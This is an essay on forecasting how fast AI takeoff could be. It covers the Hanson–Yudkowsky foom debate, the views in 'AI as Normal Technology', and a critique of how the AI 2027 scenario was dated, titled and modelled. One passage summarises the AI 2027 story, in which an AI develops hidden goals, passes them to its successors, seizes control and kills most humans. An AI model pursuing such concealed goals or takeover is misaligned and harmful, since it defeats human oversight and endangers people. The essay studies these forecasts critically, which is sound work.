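Yudkowsky summed up his keyhole argument by saying that an AI would be either slow enough to seem stuck or fast enough to count as a foom, and that this was not such a radical prediction. Hanson compared the argument to a start-up's business plan. The company studies many models of demand for its product, and almost all fall into two classes. In the slow class, demand grows much more slowly than the interest rate, and investors lose most of their million dollars. In the fast class, demand grows much faster, and profits soon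 reach billions. The company concludes that it is a great investment even if a fast model has only a 0.1% chance of being true.

Suppose a $1 million investment would pay $5 billion if it succeeded. At a 0.1% chance of success, the expected return is $5 million, five times the stake. If only one such investment in a million has ever paid off like that, the expected return is $5,000. The company can't find the probability by counting models, because fast growth may occur in half of the models somebody can write down even if almost no real companies grow that fast. Hanson looked instead at the record, in which very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions, and few nations or species have grown a thousandfold or kept accelerating for long.

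Yudkowsky pointed out that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law prevents such growth. He agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off. He argued that many things that slow a company, such as bad incentives and regulation, would not slow a single mind. Hanson replied that he didn't deny that explosions sometimes happen, but that finding models of explosive growth is weak evidence that one will. Even a single mind would tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones would be harder.

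They also disagreed about whether self-improvement is new. Hanson noted that cheaper transport lets an economy specialise more, including in making better transport. Economies contain many such loops, yet together they usually produce steady exponential growth. Yudkowsky thought AI would be new because its output would change the designer itself. Hanson thought only a very strong loop could overcome everything working against it.

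Hanson's argument shows that the antiprediction cannot supply odds, because a share of possible durations is not a probability, any more than the company's share of models is. His objection does not affect the keyhole argument's causal claim that an AI can reinvest its gains in its own mind, but it does remove the assumption that fast and slow outcomes are about equally likely.

Base rates, however, depend on which past cases count as comparable. Hanson and Yudkowsky proposed very different ones:

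| Comparable cases | What happened | What AI would do if it were similar |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups and teams of toolmakers | Very few grew enormously, and none took over the world | Almost certainly no concentrated takeoff |
| Farming and industry | Growth became vastly faster, and many groups shared the gains | A fast takeoff with many winners |
| The origin of life and of human minds | One form of life or one species ended up far ahead | A concentrated takeoff |

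The first row includes failures. The other two contain only transitions that happened, so they show what a great transition looks like but not how often an invention causes one. A forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that AI starts a new era of growth and the chance that one project wins if it does. In an invented example, two forecasters agree about the history and both put the first chance at 50%. One thinks AI resembles industry and puts the second chance at 2%, which makes 1% overall. The other thinks AI resembles the first human minds and puts the second chance at 60%, which makes 30% overall.

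### Large insights or many small ones

By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the main disagreement was over whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many small pieces it accumulates. If AI improves mainly by adding content, and developers share standards and parts, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. To do that, a project would need a rapid series of powerful insights into architecture. Even twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply its power only about a million times, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough. In the AI research he had seen, people kept reusing a few designs in systems that had far too little content. Yudkowsky, however, thought that intelligence was mostly architecture and that architecture was mostly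 deep insight.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he would be influenced by examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system, and particularly by important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. Today's LLMs fit his view in one respect, because much of their ability comes from enormous quantities of human writing. But developers can't simply take a skill out of one model and put it into another, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

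### Sixty doublings in a week

In his final summary, Hanson described Yudkowsky as predicting that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson measured the AI's capacity by something like economic output. The world has about ten billion people, so an AI that could overpower it would need about ten billion times one person's capacity, and it would start far below one person. He estimated growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings". (Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings.) Sixty doublings in a week means one every 2.8 hours, while the next era of growth that Hanson himself expected would bring at most one doubling in that week. He said that hardly any AI researchers or growth economists would expect anything like Yudkowsky's scenario.

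Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps for the last stretch, after the AI had developed nanotechnology, machinery that builds things from individual atoms. He expected the AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. He didn't say how long the stage before nanotechnology would last. If it took a year, the AI would double 7 to 20 times, or once every 18 to 55 days, which overlaps with Hanson's range of a week to a month.

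The two paces may be rates of different things. Hanson was measuring total capacity to get things done. Yudkowsky pointed to flaws in human thinking to argue that progress could continue beyond human level. He guessed that scientists could do the cognitive part of their work a thousand times faster if they stopped chasing red herrings and clinging to silly ideas. Hanson answered that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car.

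The correction changes the event to be forecast. A takeoff that may include years of preparation can happen in more ways than one that requires sixty doublings in one week, so it should get a higher probability. The preparation also gives rivals and governments time to notice the project, copy it or stop it, which makes a single winner less likely. A forecaster who gives the one-week version 0.5% still has to estimate the probability of the longer one separately.

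### Slow diffusion and missing odds

Hanson still relies on economic measures. In a more recent debate he said that he mainly watches what share of jobs AI can do more cheaply than people, and that people might still do some jobs better in 2100. Those comments are about when AI will arrive. On concentration, he argued that small parts of the world seldom outgrow the rest for long, because they mostly grow by trading with it. His opponent replied that it was the human world that grew together, and that apes didn't share in this growth and horses stopped sharing in it when people no longer needed them for transport. Hanson didn't give odds on a concentrated takeoff with either point.

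Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue for gradual change on different grounds in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI affects the world only when people turn new methods into products and build those products into their work, and that every stage has a speed limit. Narayanan uses programming as an example in slides of the same name, based on the paper. The LLM is the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and extreme personalisation comes later. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the Institute, includes among these limits the time it takes to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. *Lab vs. Life* quotes the original paper's conclusion that transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

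These limits mainly concern the use of AI in the economy. As Davidson's estimates showed, a takeoff can be much shorter when measured by what AI could do than by what it does. A company can use AI in its own research without any customers and with little reorganisation outside the company. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the argument on this point. It predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that calculations about what it can't do will be irrelevant. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even a gradual transformation can differ in kind from those that earlier technologies brought.

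Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and say that the core of their thesis is its account of cause and effect, not any particular impact. They give no probability for these scenarios, so readers can't tell whether they put the chance at 0.1% or 15%.

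The probability matters for their policy advice. They prefer resilience, meaning defences throughout society, to stopping the spread of advanced AI. They call the second approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Society would have time to build such defences if AI spreads over decades, but perhaps not if a takeoff lasts months. How much a government should spend on preparing for a takeoff that fast depends on whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in seven.

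## Possible, probable or inevitable: the 2008 debate

Hanson put a number on a sudden takeover by one AI, but Yudkowsky left readers to judge from his wording how sure he was of a foom. He could have been making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Probability of a foom | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A foom could happen | Above zero | One coherent way for it to happen that breaks no known limit |
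| A foom is the likeliest outcome | Higher than that of any alternative | A comparison with each alternative |
| A foom is bound to happen | Practically 100% | Reasons that rule out every alternative |

Suppose a forecaster has three coherent scenarios: takeoff lasts two weeks, takeoff lasts six years, or progress stalls. All three are possible, so the forecaster can't rank them by coherence alone. If the forecaster assigns them probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the two-week takeoff is the most likely outcome but probably won't happen. To call it inevitable, the forecaster would have to rule out the other two scenarios, along with any that nobody has thought of yet.

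Refuting the claim that a foom is inevitable also proves very little, because a foom with a 95% chance of happening isn't inevitable either. "A foom is possible" and "other outcomes are possible" are both true at every probability between 0 and 100%, so one person can assert the first and another the second without disagreeing.

A claim can also be nearly certain only if some condition holds. A forecaster might be 95% sure that an AI will foom once it can redesign itself, but see a 20% chance that anyone will build such an AI this century. The chance of a foom this century by that route is then 19%.

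### A complaint in the comments

Yudkowsky's post of 9 December 2008, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, contains the T-shirt arguments and the antiprediction. It opens with advice to imagine several futures instead of "concentrating all your strength into one prediction". Phil Goetz, a reader, commented that he had thought Yudkowsky was changing his position, but that the post had then returned to a single prediction. In Goetz's view, critics kept saying that outcomes other than a foom were possible, and Yudkowsky kept replying that a foom was possible, implying that this proved it inevitable. Goetz allowed that Yudkowsky might have been answering Hanson, who, as far as Goetz could recall, had never given a foom a probability above 5%.

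Goetz also complained about timing. He had said that progress toward the first genius-level AI might happen at a human pace. Yudkowsky had replied that progress must eventually become much faster, which is compatible with Goetz's claim.

Hanson replied to the comment, explaining that his figure of less than 1% was the chance that a single AI would suddenly foom into something unfriendly that takes over the world, for example by killing or enslaving everyone. He added that even a 1% risk is serious.

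Hanson's figure combines several conditions, so it can't serve as his probability of a fast takeoff. For example, a forecaster might give a sudden takeoff a 10% chance, a single winner a 20% chance if that happens, and a hostile winner a 40% chance if there is one. The chance of all three is 0.8%, which is within Hanson's limit even though the forecaster thinks a sudden takeoff is more than ten times as likely.

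A few days later Hanson explained why he cared about the size of the number. He approved of Yudkowsky's work but feared that if enough people overestimated the danger, other important scenarios would get too little attention. He thought global warming, too, was real and worth attention but overemphasised compared with other future problems.

In another comment, Goetz accepted that Yudkowsky could call a foom probable, but wanted to see equations before accepting that it was "almost inevitable". He thought diminishing returns were powerful and that nobody could judge their strength by eye. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence for a stronger claim, but equations wouldn't necessarily provide it. Yudkowsky used k for the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k stays at 1.2, explosive growth is guaranteed, but the forecaster still has to show that k will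 be 1.2 and stay there.

### Many routes to one outcome

In a post six days earlier, Yudkowsky had allowed for several courses of events and given reasons for ruling out others, including the shared takeoff he thought Hanson expected. His argument therefore did not rest only on what was possible. One course he allowed for was a fairly smooth climb to average human ability, so he had already accepted much of what Goetz said about timing.

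But the variety was mostly in the routes to a foom. Yudkowsky's post quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes on why lawyers seldom offer a jury several explanations of a crime. A prosecutor could say that the defendant killed out of greed, jealousy or revenge, and that any of these would make it murder. Dawes points out that "either A or B or C" is more probable than any one of them, although it sounds weaker. If three independent routes to a foom each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of them works is 49%. That is a good reason to list the routes, but a forecaster also has to estimate how probable a slow takeoff is, just as a jury has to consider whether the defendant is innocent. Listing more routes to a foom doesn't provide that estimate.

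Yudkowsky also ruled out a shared takeoff more firmly than his reasons justified. In the chapter that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he says he doesn't think such a future is "allowed". Yet he argues only that trade in knowledge between AIs is "less likely than it might sound" and that a single system is likely to be the one that fooms. He makes an exception if AI designs become far more compatible than they were in 2008. These reasons might justify giving a shared takeoff a probability of 10% instead of 40%, but they don't rule it out.

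On 11 December he reluctantly listed his positions without defending them. He stated without qualification that an AI which reaches a certain point "undergoes a vast increase in capability". In the next item, he wrote that a foom would "likely" be fast by human standards "if it happens at all". He had warned that he was leaving out many disclaimers to keep the list short, so a reader couldn't tell whether the unqualified statement meant 80% or 99.9%. The dispute with Goetz was about that difference.

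### A $10 bet on survival

Another commenter under the 9 December post, who used the name Unknown, predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without any attention to "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's term for giving an AI values that are good for people, and that the world wouldn't end. Unknown added that it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses. Yudkowsky offered to accept $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Unknown posted the money, and Yudkowsky confirmed that the bet was on. The *Bets registry*, an online list of bets, files it under those that will be "decided eventually".

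The optimist has to pay first in such a bet, because nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world. If the world survives, the optimist gets the money back with more on top. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the same arrangement in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, about a bet he made with Yudkowsky in 2017.

Ignoring interest, the two sides of the $10 bet break even if the chance of a payout is 1%, since 1% of $1,000 is $10. Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if the chance is lower, and Unknown does if it is higher. Waiting raises this threshold, because $10 earning 3% a year above inflation grows to about $18 in twenty years. Unknown would then need a chance of at least 1.8% to break even. A reader of Econlib (2017) made a similar point about a later bet of this kind, and added that the biggest uncertainty was whether both parties, or their heirs, would remember to settle it.

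Yudkowsky has to pay only if somebody builds a careless superintelligence and the world survives it. If nobody builds one, he keeps Unknown's $10. If the chance that somebody builds one is 50%, he breaks even when the world's chance of surviving it is 2%. If the chance of building one is only 5%, he breaks even at a survival chance of 20%. Even someone who was sure that superintelligence is impossible could take his side of the bet, so taking it doesn't imply that Yudkowsky thought a careless superintelligence had at least a 99% chance of ending the world.

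The bet is even less informative about takeoff speed. Yudkowsky owes $1,000 if a superintelligent AI turns out to be harmless and nothing if it kills everyone, whether it took a week or ten years to get there from human level. When another reader asked how long the world would have to last, Unknown suggested a week, since Yudkowsky seemed to think an AI could take over the world in that time. But that week would start only once the AI was clearly more intelligent than any human, when most of the takeoff would be over.

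Money is also a poor gauge here because its value could change. Yudkowsky himself asked whether Unknown expected it to be worth anything in that situation, and a friendly outcome might make everyone so rich that $1,000 hardly matters. Suppose both men put the chance of a payout at 5%. If Unknown values the future $1,000 like $1,000 today, the bet is worth $50 to him and costs $10. If Yudkowsky expects to be so rich by then that paying $1,000 would hurt only as much as losing $100 today, his expected cost is $5 and he receives $10. Both should accept the bet, even though they agree about the probability.

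Unknown wrote that Yudkowsky's willingness to bet had surprised him and had moved him "a very small amount" towards Yudkowsky's position. A shift of that size seems about right given the stakes of the bet.

### The live debate of 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Hanson conceded at the start that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the problem. "My only dispute is the perceptions of probability," he said. He objected to treating a sudden takeover by one AI in a basement as the main thing likely to happen.

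The distinction was still blurred during the discussion. An audience member asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could let someone take over the world today. Hanson had no doubt that it could, and thought one the size of a phone probably could too. When he also granted that future machines would work very fast, Yudkowsky told him he seemed to be "conceding much more probability".

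Yudkowsky had a point, because a foom requires such powerful programs to be possible. But Hanson mainly doubted that one team would build them far ahead of everyone else. Suppose he had given the programs a 50% chance of being possible and, if they are, one team a 2% chance of getting that far ahead. Becoming certain that the programs are possible would raise his probability of a foom from 1% to 2%.

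Hanson described one route to a sudden lead that he took more seriously: whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. An emulation is useless until it is accurate enough to work, and then it can do whatever the person could. If computing is already cheap when the first one works, its makers could run many copies at once. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson thought such a threshold was more than 50% likely. Hanson answered that it depended on which of the necessary technologies came last, and that computing would probably still be expensive. The exchange was more productive than most because it turned a possibility into a question about the order of particular inventions, on which people can gather evidence.

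The motion itself held that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. This is a claim about concentration, and its threshold depends on who counts as a first mover. Hanson said that Edinburgh gained some advantage from starting the industrial revolution but didn't take over the world, whereas northern Europe came closer to doing so. If Edinburgh is the standard, an AI company could exceed it without coming close to world domination. If a whole region counts as a first mover, a dozen competing companies in one country might together satisfy the motion.

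The motion also did not specify a probability, so someone who thought its claim 55% likely and someone who thought it 99% likely would have voted the same way. Over the course of the debate, the number of people for the motion fell from 45 to 32 and the number against fell from 40 to 33, so Hanson won by one vote. He told the audience that they should be undecided, and later wrote that the result was probably weak evidence about him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

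### The agreement theorem

During the debate Yudkowsky called it embarrassing that the two of them still disagreed, because both knew a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. The theorem concerns two ideal reasoners who start with the same probabilities and update them correctly on the evidence they get. If each one's current probability for an event is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal.

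Yudkowsky had explained the idea in December 2008 with a fair coin that someone has already tossed. You have evidence that it landed heads and say "80%", or odds of 4 to 1. A reasoner with separate evidence hears you and replies "25%", or odds of 1 to 3. If that reasoner has already given your evidence full weight, its own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1 to turn 4 to 1 into 1 to 3. You should therefore accept 25%.

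The argument fails if the other reasoner doesn't fully trust you. Suppose it treats your 4-to-1 evidence as worth only 2 to 1. Its own evidence then favours tails by only 6 to 1. If you are confident that your evidence was worth 4 to 1, combining the two gives you odds of 4 to 6 for heads, or 40%. You now say 40%, the other says 25%, and you disagree about how far to trust your judgement. Yudkowsky thought that at this stage real arguments trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise".

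Yudkowsky and Hanson had reached that stage. Hanson asked what Yudkowsky knew that nobody else did and, if he had such revolutionary clues, why he couldn't tell people. Hanson also relied on growth economists. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he would trust them about AI, because all their professional experience was with humans.

Yudkowsky listed three excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person clearly has flawed arguments, isn't taking yours into account, or is too self-confident. He noted that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson added that if your opponent would persist only with such clear grounds, then his persistence is evidence against you, and you should back down.

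Hanson and Yudkowsky also did not meet the theorem's conditions for simpler reasons. They compared AI with different past cases, so their initial probabilities were probably different. They had also never exchanged probabilities for the same event. Hanson's figure was for a hostile takeover by one AI, and Yudkowsky had given no figure for that or for a foom in general.

### The word "inevitable"

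Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, draw a similar distinction between strong transformationalists, who consider it certain that AI will transform society, and weak transformationalists, who consider it probable. They count the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge among the strong transformationalists. In 1983 Vinge published what they describe as the first statement that a technological singularity, a radical break in human history, was inevitable. He thought the process leading to it couldn't yet be predicted and was "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil later based his certainty on a law of accelerating returns. He accepted that each technology levels off, but argued that new ones keep replacing the old, so overall progress remains exponential.

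In 2009, Bostrom made the weaker claim that a radical transformation depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He argued that both were likely but not guaranteed.

Fisher and Severini think the case that advanced AI is on the horizon rests on three assumptions: that intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it, that the long-run pattern of history will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. To call the outcome inevitable, a forecaster has to be certain of all three. If each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. To be 99% sure of all three, a forecaster would have to be about 99.7% sure of each.

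A forecast is easier to defend if it needs fewer assumptions. Yudkowsky told the 2011 audience that continued technological progress is enough for AI to arrive eventually, even if that progress doesn't accelerate. Dropping the assumption of acceleration strengthens the case for eventual arrival, but it doesn't show how fast AI would improve afterwards.

Sceptics can be too certain as well. The forecaster Theodore Modis argued against Kurzweil that growth under competition always levels off. He fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Modis had said his estimate was only notional. He was right that the percentage of the population using the internet must level off, but this didn't tell him at what level.

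Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that are sure advanced AI is coming will race to build it first, and the race may bring it about. This is plausible, though they support it with an argument about incentives rather than evidence of what drove particular decisions. A race may not require certainty. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the first project to succeed will dominate the world, that may be enough reason to try to be first.

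## The case for publishing one detailed scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a takeoff. They wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy. The scenario has dates, a growth curve and a cast of companies and governments, all of which Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast lacked.

### A takeoff of nine months

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI to speed up its own AI research. Its competitors are 3–9 months behind, and in February 2027 China steals one of its models to catch up. In March OpenBrain gets a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming for AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and that is cheap enough to run in many copies. By August AI is also better than the best human AI researcher, by November it is vastly better than any human researcher, and in December it is superintelligent.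 Meanwhile, signs appear that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing. The AI trains its successors to share its goals, gradually takes control of almost everything, and kills nearly all humans in 2030. In the other, the company spends a few months on safer methods and ends up with AI that does what people want.

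The AI 2027 team wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the second ending let the team work out what success would require. They also worried that if they published only one ending, readers would think they were more certain of disaster than they were.

The two endings don't reveal how unsure the authors were about speed, because even the slowdown lasts only a few months. For that, a reader has to turn to AI Futures Project's supplement on takeoff, which gives medians and 80% ranges on the assumption that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027:

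| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes the best human AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| AI is vastly better than the best AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The story's takeoff lasts nine months, fairly close to its authors' median forecast of thirteen, but their 80% range runs from three months to more than seventy years. The scenario itself includes a milder warning that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, in which case the year's progress would take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

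### Why the authors wrote a story

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They think it is still worth trying, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. Having to describe everything made them notice questions they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was.

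For the hopeful ending, the team tried for a while to write a version in which two or three months were not enough to make the AI safe but things still went well. Lifland says they couldn't come up with anything that seemed realistic, because it needed such favourable geopolitics. A forecaster who only assigns probabilities could give a long, successful slowdown a 10% chance without noticing that they had no idea how governments would bring it about. Failing to think of a way doesn't show that there isn't one, but it is a reason to reconsider the 10%.

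The authors also wanted people to disagree with them in detail. AI Futures Project's *About Us* offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. One reader who agreed with much of the story went through it month by month and gave rival predictions. This reader thought it was a serious mistake to put OpenBrain at least three months ahead, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and spies copy what they can, which should keep several companies close together. Someone who had read only "takeoff will probably take about a year" would have had no reason to raise this point, which matters a great deal for whether one project wins.

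The third reason is that a story makes a fast takeoff easier to imagine. Lifland thought many people talked about AI taking over without describing what it would look like. He also thought readers find a story more pressing than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. A story helps most with readers who had dismissed a fast takeoff because they couldn't picture it, though they still need another source to learn how probable it is.

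None of these reasons favours publishing one story over several. The team has run a role-playing exercise more than thirty times, always starting from April 2027 in the scenario. Most runs end in superintelligence, but they differ in whether the AI does what people want. China invades Taiwan in some runs, and a few escalate to world war. The exercise starts in April because the team considers that the last point in the story that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The takeoff lasts from March to December, so nearly all of it comes after that point.

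A better argument for a single story is the effort needed to write more. Lifland says moving the dates by a year or two, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have been a lot of work. Writing three scenarios in the same detail might have taken the team years, and three short ones would have exposed fewer gaps.

### How the story got its year

Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The team considered moving the nearly finished story back by about a year, but kept 2027 and disclosed the change to his median in the first footnote. Lifland has explained that the project was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, not the team's average. The other authors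 found 2027 plausible enough to go along with it.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians at the time of publication. Two other published medians come from people who worked on the supporting forecasts but did not write the scenario. One is Nikola Jurkovic's, listed in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, and the other belongs to FutureSearch, a forecasting company:

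| Forecaster | Milestone | Median in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author | AGI | 2028 |
| Eli Lifland, co-author | AGI | 2031 |
| Eli Lifland, co-author | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Nikola Jurkovic, supporting forecast | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| FutureSearch, supporting forecast | Superhuman coder | 2033 |

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about three years before Lifland's median.

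A reader called it a bit disingenuous to choose the most likely year over a middle one. Lifland answered that he saw no problem as long as the choice fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. He said he had considered *AI 2027* about an 80th-percentile scenario for aggressiveness, which is within that range and means he gave roughly a 20% chance to things going even faster.

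Very different scenarios can satisfy this rule. The invented forecaster from the beginning gives a 30% chance of a takeoff under a year and a 15% chance of one over ten years. If the 30% is spread evenly over the first year, the 15th percentile is six months and the 85th is ten years, and a story of either length would satisfy the rule. Readers would get opposite impressions of the same beliefs unless they also learned where the story falls in the range, so openness is the more important half of the rule.

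Another participant defended the early date by comparing it to planning a project. Someone might expect a project to take six months but list only four months of work when asked to write out the steps. The other two months allow for delays, some of which nobody can identify in advance. The six-month figure is better for planning, while the four-month list is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise. The reader who had objected replied that, by that reasoning, 2027 was the date if nothing went wrong, and "as expected" meant somewhere between 2028 and 2031.

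The comparison explains well why a step-by-step story tends to give an earlier date than its author's median, but it doesn't describe how this story got its date. The year 2027 began as Kokotajlo's median, which should already have allowed for delays, and it became an early date only when he moved his median later.

### The title

*Comments on AI 2027* calls the scenario's name "very odd", since the published medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Its author argues that if the scenario was meant to warn people, then by the forecasters' own estimates events would falsify the warning just before people needed it. The reply beneath the post was that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for each author of the timelines forecast, and that the people with medians of 2028 and 2033 hadn't written the scenario. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because when a forecaster's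 median is later than the year in the title, that year will probably pass without the event, even if no other year is more likely.

Yudkowsky disliked the title too. He thought it traded credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025, but said he hadn't complained because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have chosen a different title if Yudkowsky had complained. They had picked the title after a survey, in which Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

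Other critics feared that if nothing dramatic had happened by 2028, the public would dismiss AI safety as it dismissed the 2012 apocalypse in 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern and said the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at the start or taken the time to set the story later. A defender of the early date argued that it is right to warn people about a serious danger that may come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. That is a sound reason to warn people, but a title such as "AI could take off as early as 2027" would also have done so.

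The critics' fear of a conspicuous miss looks weaker in December 2026 than it did then. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the events that the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029, which would be late but not a complete miss. The criticism of the title still holds, because nobody could have known this when the title was chosen.

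### An unusually smooth story

The story largely follows what seemed most likely to happen next. One critic pointed out that this leaves out wars, tariffs on chips, terrorist attacks and corporate scandals, each unlikely in any given month. Some surprises could speed AI up, but the critic thought others could slow it down by much more. A story without surprises will therefore tend to be too fast.

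Lifland accepts much of this. He gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It has a 60% chance of happening at least once in the thirty months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, but a story that always takes the most likely next step will never include it. The authors tried to correct for this, and he thinks they probably didn't go far enough. But any particular shock they added would itself be improbable, and critics could cite it as a reason to dismiss the whole story.

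The problem affects the date more than the speed. The same event has only a 24% chance of occurring during the nine-month takeoff itself. A five-year takeoff would leave much more time for disruptions.

### The models behind the dates

Supplementary forecasts with simulations accompanied the story. A computational physicist examined the code of one, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), and published a long critique. That forecast predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive, not how fast takeoff goes afterwards. The criticism is still relevant to speed, because the takeoff supplement also relies on estimates that no data could settle.

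One version of the timelines model tracks the longest task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete 80% of the time. It starts at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In the variant that the physicist criticised most, every further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

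However large n is, this never exceeds 45, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length within 45 months, whether AI starts out able to do 15-minute tasks or almost nothing. Suppose the goal is a task that takes a person ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year. The curve reaches that length in about 37 months if AI starts with 15-minute tasks, and only about eight months later if it starts with 15-nanosecond tasks, which are 60 billion times shorter.

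When someone made this change in the full simulation, which also includes slower curves, the median moved to 2035 but the most likely date was still in 2026. The physicist also objected that the model used a fixed 10% figure, with no range and little justification, although it was one of the model's most influential numbers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument, admitted that a graph they had publicised didn't show a typical run of the model, and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But they kept their conclusion, arguing that nobody has the data for a purely empirical forecast and that theirs was the least bad forecast available. An updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027.

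According to AXRP's interview, the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the two supplements mostly explained reasoning the team had already used. A flaw in the curve therefore damages the story less than it would if the curve had produced the date. For the same reason, the simulations support the story less than a reader might assume from seeing them next to it.

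Another reader complained that the front page should have described the work as the authors' best guess, reached by using mathematics to combine their intuitions. Lifland mostly agreed, though he objected to calling the intuitions arbitrary. He had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because some readers might dismiss a forecast that he considered informative. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer to the takeoff supplement that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The reader doubted that disclaimers would help, since the citations, statistics and month-by-month detail suggested a precision that the authors didn't claim.

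### How newspapers read the year

At the end of 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and several other newspapers carried similar stories.

In January 2026 AI Futures Project replied that much of this coverage had compared the authors' old mode, the 2027 in the title, with their new medians. The newspapers correctly reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast back, but they overstated the change. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is about two and a half years, rather than the three and a half years implied by counting from the title. He and Lifland moved their dates forward again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Some articles also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, or attributed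 Lifland's estimates, which the model's website displayed by default, to Kokotajlo.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* admits that the comparison was "tricky" because its authors hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. In the discussion under it, they said they had written to every publication. One replied and denied that anything in its article was wrong.

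The same mistake could easily happen with takeoff speed. The invented forecaster's most likely band is "under a year" and the median is two years. If the forecaster publishes an eight-month scenario one year and the median the next, a newspaper could report that the expected length of takeoff has tripled, even though the forecaster's probabilities haven't changed.

Takeoff speed hardly came up in this dispute. The authors said they were writing about arrival dates because the articles had, and noted that takeoff is at least as important to forecast but gets far less attention. They had themselves encouraged the focus on dates by putting a year in the title.

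### *AI 2040*

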